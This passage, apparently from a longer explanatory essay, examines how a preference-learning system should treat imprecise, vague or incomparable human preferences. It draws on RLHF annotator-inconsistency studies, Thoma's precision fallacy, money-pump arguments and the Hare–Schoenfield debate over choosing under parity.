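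However, the learner could let the size of the errors differ between pairs. One utility would then fit every row of the table again, and Benavoli and colleagues show that this works for any pair of options. This assumption is also reasonable, since people might well judge a single hidden value less accurately when the options have different strengths. So the pattern is evidence against errors of constant size, but it does not show that the person has two utilities.

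The average weight of 0.5 may not represent anything the person wants. Benavoli and colleagues describe it as the weight the person intends to use. Someone who intends to weigh the two utilities equally almost has a precise preference, but carries it out badly. But if 0.5 is only the middle of their fluctuations, a learner who reports that *x* is better by 0.5 has summarised the person's choices without discovering what the person wants.

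### When errors lean one way

The annotators who help train language models contradict themselves. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have worked hard on combining annotators' preferences but have rarely asked whether those preferences exist. They point out that RLHF relies on each annotator having a preference, on the task capturing it, and on the combined answers recovering the truth.

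Ghafouri and colleagues examined two sets of ratings. In the first, called PRISM, people rated answers from language models on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical answer to an identical prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 the other.

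Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, in which the person has no preference and answers only because someone asked. They classified another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. Four seemed to come from confusion about the task, and one from a real but unsettled view. These figures cover only cases already found inconsistent, so they do not show that most annotators lack preferences. The classification also depends on judgements about content, such as whether anyone could have a real preference about a greeting.

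In the second set, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings, and judged that in three of the pairs the two prompts meant the same thing despite their different wording. In 17% of the comparisons for these three pairs, the same person's ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and an equivalent request at 0.

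Averaging over many annotators would remove such errors if they went equally often in both directions, but the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points lower on average. The correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This compares different people, so it does not show that each inconsistent annotator would give higher ratings if they were more careful. Part of the relationship may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely give two prompts ratings 15 points apart, so they will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would lead to better reward models.

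Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the defence that richer noise models could account for these patterns. A developer can give each annotator their own typical error and bias, and let some prompts produce more error than others. This would fit the data better and would sometimes be enough. They accept that if someone picks one answer over another in 75% of contexts, treating this as a weak preference and training on it can be defensible.

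Still, a model can account for a group's bias without identifying the true value. Suppose the consistent annotators give a set of prompts an average of 70 and the inconsistent ones give it 57. The true figure may be 70, with the inconsistent annotators too permissive, or 57, with the consistent ones too strict. A model that allows each group its own bias fits both possibilities equally well. To settle on a value, the developer has to assume that one group is unbiased or that the two biases cancel out.

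A richer noise model cannot find a preference that does not exist. If an annotator rates the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, the model would estimate a value of about 53 with a large error. But if the annotator had no view about the greeting, 53 is only the average of three numbers they happened to give. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, instead of treating them as very noisy preferences.

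### If the ignorance can never be removed

Some defenders of the ignorance account think that people have precise preferences but may never be able to know them. If they are right, a learner may estimate the hidden value, but only as a spread of possible values.

As in the noisy-reading model, more readings cannot remove an error that they all share. Suppose a person's readings of the lottery's value have a typical error of £1, half the variance is shared, and the learner collects 100 readings. If the learner wrongly treats all the errors as independent, it will report a 90% range only 33p wide, when the range should be £2.34 wide. The learner would also need some basis for believing that half the variance is shared, since the 100 readings do not show the size of an error common to them all.

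The learner could avoid the problem by *defining* the lottery's value as the amount at which the person takes the money half the time, but it could then no longer treat a consistent lean towards guaranteed money as a mistake.

Reporting a single figure also affects whether the learner lets the person decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, a learner that is certain of what the person wants will never do better by letting them decide. In their 1,000 simulated cases, each with 30 noisy comparisons, the learner that used only a single best estimate never left the decision to the person.

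Suppose a learner is certain that a lottery is worth £24.80 to a person and can swap it for £25.50. Swapping without asking gains 70p. The person's judgments of the lottery's value have a typical error of £1, so if asked, they will agree only about 76% of the time, and asking gains 53p on average. Now suppose the learner thinks the value is equally likely to be anything from £23.50 to £26.50. Swapping without asking gains 50p on average, but asking gains about 55p, because the person is more likely to refuse when the lottery is worth more to them. This advantage depends on the person's errors being unbiased. If they always undervalue the lottery by £1, they will agree to many swaps they should refuse, and asking gains less than the learner expects.

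## When a learner must not invent a precise preference, and how it can still act

Asking before swapping someone's lottery for £25.50 is a good way to handle a value that exists but is hard to find. But on the accounts that deny a hidden ranking, no exact value exists inside the imprecision interval, so a learner that reports one has made it up. Some analysts accept that people's preferences are often unsettled but still report a precise figure, because they think a rational person would have one.

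### The precision fallacy

Thoma calls this reasoning the *precision fallacy* and illustrates it with someone looking for a flat. Flat A is small and tasteful, with a short commute, but far from nature. Flat B is large and close to nature, but tacky and far from work. This person chooses A one day and B the next, and each time would pay an extra euro to get that day's choice.

The tenant also compares three other flats by counting their advantages:

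| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | close |
| D | medium | short | far |
| E | large | long | medium |

D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature. The tenant therefore prefers D to C, E to D and C to E, which violates transitivity.

Preference purification would replace these choices with a single consistent ranking and use it to measure the tenant's welfare, meaning what is good for them by their own lights. Thoma grants that the standard theory of rational choice is correct, and argues that this still does not follow:

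1. Rationality requires the tenant to have complete and transitive preferences that don't change without good reason.
2. So the tenant ought to settle on one ranking of the flats.
3. The tenant's desires do not fix how much space makes up for a longer commute, so several rankings would fit both the theory and those desires.
4. Nothing else about the tenant makes one of these the ranking they ought to have.
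5. So until the tenant settles on a ranking, it can be indeterminate which flat is better for them, and an analyst has no basis for assigning them a particular one.

The fallacy is to infer from step 2 that an analyst can measure the tenant's welfare precisely. Similarly, a new country ought to decide which side of the road to drive on, but nobody can work out the answer before it decides.

The tenant's welfare may stay indeterminate even after they pick a ranking and stick to it, if what they care about hasn't changed.

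Thoma makes the same point about risk, using a problem Maurice Allais devised in 1953. People first choose between a certain €250 million and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 89 pay €250 million, ten pay €1.25 billion and one pays nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of €250 million and a 10% chance of €1.25 billion. Many people take the certain sum in the first choice and the chance at the larger prize in the second. This combination violates standard theory, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of €250 million removed from both options. Someone who chose this way could become consistent by taking more risk in the first choice or less in the second. Thoma hypothesizes that often no psychological fact settles which change would better reflect their attitude to risk.

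This is a strong objection to the inference, but it isn't evidence that any particular person's preferences are unsettled. Thoma accepts that someone with independent reasons to believe in hidden precise preferences need not commit the fallacy.

Thoma describes two harms of measuring welfare too precisely. One is overcorrection. Suppose the tenant can switch between flats A and B at no cost, and nothing settles which is better for them. An analyst who has calculated that A is better may push the tenant towards it, which interferes with their freedom without making them better off.

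The other harm is that the analyst's own values may determine which preference a person is said to have, without anyone noticing. People who design nudges tend to assume that consumers really want the healthier of two snacks, even when a consumer's desires are consistent with choosing either one. Thoma finds a similar bias in methods that use prospect theory to correct people's choices about risk, because these methods treat neutrality towards risk as what people really want.

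Thoma thinks analysts can either use a method that leaves some options unranked or admit that they are measuring something other than what people want. For example, where patients' desires leave a choice open, a health service might decide to favour the option that adds more years of life. Thoma thinks this can be legitimate if the service is open about it and subject to democratic control. But the service would then be applying its own standard, and could no longer claim to be only helping patients get what they want.

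### How wrong an invented value would be

The accounts disagree about what is wrong with claiming that the person with the response table values the lottery at £25.60:

| Account | "The lottery is worth exactly £25.60" | "The person prefers the lottery to £25" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | true or false | true or false |
| Vagueness | true on one sharpening, so indeterminate | true on some sharpenings, so indeterminate |
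| Incomparability, rough equality or parity | false | false |

The bottom row assumes that the relation holds among the person's own attitudes, and not just between the options.

On the vagueness account, £25.60 is arbitrary but not determinately false. A learner could adopt it as a working figure, much as the law sets an exact age of adulthood even though people mature gradually. It would have to present the figure as a stipulation, because £24.40 would be just as good. The learner would also need a reason other than accuracy for using the figure, such as the convenience of a single number.

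If the lottery and the money are on a par or incomparable, a learner that gives this person a complete ranking will be wrong about nearly every row in which they are unsure. Calling its figure a best estimate would not fix this, because the person has no precise value for the lottery to estimate. The learner can truthfully report that the person prefers the lottery to £23, prefers £27 to the lottery, and has no preference between the lottery and the amounts between those two.

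Theories of vagueness also bear on AI design. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue that mathematics alone cannot resolve vagueness about what makes a system safe, and that developers have to deliberate with the people it affects. Collecting more data could help developers locate a sharp but unknown boundary for "safe", but if the word has no such boundary, somebody has to decide where to draw the line. If two designs are safe in ways that nobody can compare, even an agreed definition may not make one safer than the other.

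### Whether every action implies a weighting

A learner can decline to rank the lottery against £25, but it may still have to hand over one or the other. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that representing conflicting values separately only postpones the problem. When the system acts, it must weight the values implicitly, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a human. Spizzirri thinks that implicit weighting brings back the common scale the system was supposed to avoid, that breaking ties arbitrarily gives up the claim to follow human values, and that asking about every decision is impractical at scale.

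One reply is that a learner can pick an option for someone without attributing to them a preference for it. Suppose a learner tosses a coin and hands over a lottery ticket instead of £25. A learner that had assigned the lottery a value of £25.60 would do the same, but it would also choose the ticket over £25.50 and pay up to 60p to exchange £25 for it. The coin toss commits the first learner to neither of those further choices, so a single pick need not reflect a hidden weighting.

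This reply is less convincing for a system that makes the same kind of choice many times. Spizzirri's example is content moderation, where freedom of expression can conflict with users' safety. If a system leaves up every borderline post, it favours expression, whether or not anyone intended that. Tossing a coin for each post would avoid that pattern, but two people who wrote nearly identical posts could be treated differently. A fixed policy may be better, but someone has to defend it as a policy choice, because users' preferences don't imply it.

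Spizzirri's complaint about arbitrary choice also seems too strong. A system can follow a person's preferences where they have them and choose arbitrarily only where they don't. For example, the learner with the coin would still refuse to swap the lottery for £23.

Spizzirri makes a better point about *assistance games*, in which a system starts out uncertain about a person's utility function and learns about it from what they do. Being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. A learner that models only the first kind of uncertainty will treat every answer of "not sure" as missing information, however long it has been asking.

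### Ranking only what is settled

Thoma's example of a method that leaves some options unranked comes from a 2009 paper by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. The method ranks one option above another only if the person's choices favour it consistently across contexts. If their choices vary and the analyst can't identify a clear mistake, such as a false belief, the method leaves the two options unranked.

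Suppose someone fills in the response table three times, with the rows in a different order each time. They start taking the money at £24.50 in the first table, £25.50 in the second and £26 in the third. The lottery then ranks above every sum up to £24 and below every sum from £26. The method does not rank £24.50, £25 or £25.50 against the lottery. If the analyst learns that the person misread the odds in the third table, the analyst can leave that table out, and £25.50 then ranks above the lottery too.

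The method avoids inventing a value, but it can still rank too many pairs of options or too few. Someone who is unsure about seven rows may always take the money in them out of habit. Because their choices are consistent, the method ranks the money above the lottery in those rows, even though the person says they have no settled preference there. Someone with a true value of £24.80 might take the lottery over £27 in a rare slip, and a strict application of the method would then leave those two unranked. The method works best if the analyst also records when people say they are unsure and allows for occasional errors.

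As Thoma reports, Bernheim argues that the method can still guide policy, for example on default contributions to pension plans. It justifies fewer interventions than preference purification because it doesn't treat every inconsistency as a mistake.

A learner that already has a set of utility functions for someone can similarly rule out an option only if every function ranks another available option above it. Suppose the choice is between the lottery, £23, £25 and £25.50. Every function ranks £23 below the lottery and £25 below £25.50, so the learner removes £23 and £25. It keeps the lottery and £25.50, because some functions rank the lottery higher and others rank £25.50 higher.

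This rule sometimes keeps an option that no function ranks first. Suppose the person with no settled rate for trading apples against oranges can have ten apples, ten oranges, or the bag with four of each. The rule keeps the bag because neither the ten apples nor the ten oranges beat it on every weighting. But on each weighting, one of them is worth at least 5, while the bag is worth only 4.

Even this cautious approach depends on why the person is unsure. On the vagueness account, the learner should remove the bag, because a better option is definitely available, even though nothing settles which one it is. If the person instead definitely lacks a preference between the bag and either alternative, there is no particular option they would rather have, so the learner has less reason to remove the bag.

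### Asking, and what pairwise questions miss

The learner can also ask for more information, but the form of the question matters. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who want a decision rule to serve several priorities at once. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or discomfort with choosing, in 18 of 20 earlier interviews about who should receive a kidney. Standard methods, which have people pick one of two options in each case, treat any hesitation as noise.

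Some priorities concern the combined result of several decisions, so they are hard to express one decision at a time. Suppose a rule will give each of two equally valuable goods to either Ann or Bob, and someone mainly wants each of them to get one. This person can't use fairness to choose who gets the first good without knowing who will get the second. Across the possibilities, giving it to Ann is fair exactly as often as giving it to Bob, so fairness cancels out. If the person also cares slightly more about Ann because she is a relative, they will choose Ann both times. A learner that follows these answers would give Ann both goods, which is close to the worst result by the person's own standards.

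Flanigan and Si prove that more questions of this kind cannot reveal a priority that cancels out in this way, and they suggest asking people about their priorities directly. Their example also suggests that someone might say "not sure" despite having a clear preference about the overall rule, because the question leaves out what they need to know to apply that rule.

Flanigan and Si then simulated people who had to choose despite being torn. These people had five priorities with different weights. When torn, they flipped a coin, followed their most important priority or favoured the candidate most like themselves. On average, the rules learned from their answers lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the utility at stake in a typical decision. In the worst cases, the loss was 17% to 39% of the largest amount that could be at stake.

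Letting people say they were undecided made learning much faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03%, compared with 1.2% for forced choices without any of these distortions. Throwing away the undecided cases led to a loss of 1.8%. Asking people whether they were torn or simply indifferent added almost nothing.

The gain is easiest to understand if people have weights to learn, as the simulations assume. Being torn between two candidates then suggests that the priorities on each side have similar total weight. If a real person has no settled weights, answering "undecided" won't help the learner estimate them, but it is still the correct answer and the learner should keep it. Real people might also choose "undecided" to avoid thinking, whereas the simulated people reported indecision honestly.

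Finally, the learner can leave the choice to the person. This is the natural solution when nothing favours either option, and the person might even form a new preference by committing to one. But Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a learner that assumes complete preferences, because they may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. The learner may then trust the person's judgement less and take over decisions that the person should be making. It can avoid this by recording such a choice as a decision and not as evidence of an existing preference.

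### Money pumps

Leaving options unranked seems to expose people to losses. Suppose a learner holds £25.50 for someone. The person has no preference between the money and the lottery, so the learner may swap the money for the lottery. It may later swap the lottery for £25 for the same reason. The person has then lost 50p, although neither swap went against their preferences. A *money pump* is a series of trades like this that leaves someone definitely worse off. Thoma considers money-pump arguments the most persuasive case for requiring precise preferences.

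The money-pump argument is weaker against incomplete preferences than against circular ones. The tenant who prefers D to C, E to D and C to E would pay a small fee for each swap because they want to make it. Someone with incomplete preferences may make the damaging swaps but does not prefer to make them. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) accordingly notes that money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

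A learner can also protect the person by remembering what it has given up on their behalf. It would never swap what the person has for something they rank below one of those options. After exchanging £25.50 for the lottery, the learner would refuse to swap the lottery for £25 but could still accept £25.50 or more. As long as the person can keep what they have, this rule never forces them to accept a definite loss.

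Once the learner turns down £26 to keep the lottery, it must refuse every smaller sum, just as it would if it had a precise ranking that put the lottery's value at £26 or more. These refusals reflect past trades, not the person's tastes. For someone else with exactly the same tastes who had never been offered £26, the learner could accept £24.50.

Even if money pumps showed that everyone ought to have precise preferences, that would establish only the second step of Thoma's argument. A person would be safe from the pump whether they valued the lottery at £24 or £26.

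### Two boxes and an extra 50p

Uncertainty raises a further problem for people with incomplete preferences. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) discusses people who have no preference between two things, even when either one is slightly improved. The person with the response table is in this position with the lottery and £25.

Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the lottery ticket and which gets £25, and then adds 50p to the left box:

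| Coin | Left box | Right box | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | ticket and 50p | £25 | none |
| Tails | £25.50 | ticket | none |

Under one plausible rule, the person should take the left box because each box is equally likely to contain the ticket or the £25, and the left one also has 50p. Every utility function in the person's set gives the left box a higher average utility. Under another plausible rule, the person need not take the left box if they are certain that they don't prefer its contents to those of the right box. They have no preference between the contents however the coin landed, so they may take either box.

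Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends the second rule. In her main example, you can give money to a meals programme or an arts programme, and the two are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you don't remember which is which. If you drive east, you can also give a traveller a lift. Schoenfield argues that you may still drive west, because what matters is how much good you do, and you know that going east will not do more good than going west. She holds that averages are useful only as a guide to doing good, and a theory that requires you to go east does not help you do more good.

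Hare is sympathetic to the opposite conclusion. The argument is that any reason you have to drive west is also a reason to drive east, since either road might lead to either office, and giving the traveller a lift is an extra reason to go east. Schoenfield replies that this depends on how you describe the reasons. If your reason for going west is to help *whichever programme is in the west*, it isn't a reason to go east. She adds that people feel drawn to the lift because it would normally matter. Usually you can't rule out that the programmes are equally good, and if they are, the lift makes going east better.

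Francis and Gustafsson think the financial and other considerations should be added up separately. In their example, a coin flip determines whether each of two options leads to a career as a lawyer or as a poet, and one option also adds a dollar to the salary. The extra dollar slightly improves the person's chances of a good income and doesn't change their chances of fulfilment, so income favours the option with the dollar and fulfilment is neutral.

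They also argue against a natural way of supporting Schoenfield's rule, which is to ignore any state of the world in which the person has no preference between the results. Suppose a three-sided die determines what each of three gambles pays:

| Gamble | Side 1 | Side 2 | Side 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | £25.50 | lottery | £25 |
| G2 | £25 | £25.50 | lottery |
| G3 | lottery | £25 | £25.50 |

G1 is better than G2 on side 1, and the person has no preference between them on the other two sides. If sides without a preference never count, the person should prefer G1 to G2. They should also prefer G2 to G3 because of side 2, and G3 to G1 because of side 3, which makes a cycle. Schoenfield could avoid this cycle, because she says only that people *may* decline the extra benefit in some cases, not that sides without a preference never count.

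On the vagueness account, the case for the left box is stronger. The 50p has a different effect on each sharpening:

| If the lottery is worth | Gain from the left box on heads | Gain on tails | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £24 | −50p | £1.50 | 50p |
| £25 | 50p | 50p | 50p |
| £26 | £1.50 | −50p | 50p |

On every sharpening, the left box is better for at least one result of the toss, so the person can't be certain that its contents are no better. Schoenfield doubts that appealing to indeterminacy solves the problem, and asks how it could be determinately true that someone ought to take one option when they are certain that neither is determinately better. A defender of the vagueness account can answer that the average gain is 50p on every sharpening, even though different sharpenings can disagree about which result produces it.

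The dispute continues. *Hard Choices Made Harder* starts from Hare's puzzle and derives the impossibility result that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible constraints.

A learner choosing on the person's behalf can avoid most of the difficulty by taking the left box, which Hare's reasoning supports and Schoenfield's rule permits. The disagreement matters if the person asks for the right box. If the person ought to take the left one, the learner might point out the extra 50p and ask whether they are sure. If Schoenfield is right, the person has made no mistake for the learner to correct.

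### Comparing the two mistakes

A learner usually doesn't know whether someone has a hidden value, so it has to consider what happens if it guesses wrong. Suppose it infers from the person's choices that the lottery ticket is worth £25.60 to them. They have £25, and the learner can charge them 30p to swap the £25 for the ticket.

| | Learner makes the exchange | Learner leaves the £25 alone |
|---|---|---|
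| The lottery is worth £25.60 | the person gains 30p | the person misses a gain of 30p |
| Nothing fixes an exact value | the person pays 30p for no determinate gain | the person loses nothing determinate |

If no exact value exists, the exchange isn't determinately a loss either. On the vagueness account, it is a gain on sharpenings that value the ticket above £25.30 and a loss on those that value it below. If the ticket and the money are on a par, the exchange makes the person neither better nor worse off. They pay the fee, but they receive the ticket in return, and they don't prefer £25 to the ticket minus 30p.

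The harm becomes definite if the learner's estimate changes. Suppose that after a few more choices it estimates the lottery's value at £24.40. Swapping the ticket back for £25 now seems to gain the person 60p, or 30p after another 30p fee, so the learner makes the swap. The person ends up with what they started with, minus 60p in fees. This could also happen to someone with a real value, but the learner's estimates should eventually settle if their errors are unbiased. If it is only tracking arbitrary choices, its estimates can keep changing and prompting new trades.

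The opposite mistake is to assume that the person has no exact value when the learner just hasn't found it out. Suppose the lottery does have an exact value to the person, and the learner thinks it is equally likely to be anything from £23.50 to £26.50. With no fee, the ticket and £25 look equally good on average. If a few questions could reveal the value, the learner could then choose the better option and gain the person about 38p on average per choice. A learner that takes "not sure" as final never asks, so the person misses that gain every time the choice comes up.

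This mistake can be much worse when the choice is more important. A patient who drives for a living might be unable to decide between tablets and injections because nobody has told them that the tablets would make it unsafe to drive. If they knew, they would firmly choose the injections. A system that records the two treatments as incomparable and picks one at random will give half of such patients the tablets, which they would have refused.

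So the learner should first give people the relevant facts, then ask again in a different way. If the answers become firmer and agree with each other, it can reasonably treat the earlier doubt as ignorance. If they still vary with how it asks, it should stop looking for an exact value and let the person choose. How long it should keep asking depends on the stakes. With £25 and a lottery ticket, even perfect information is worth only about 38p, so a question or two is probably enough, but the patient would have good reason to answer many more.
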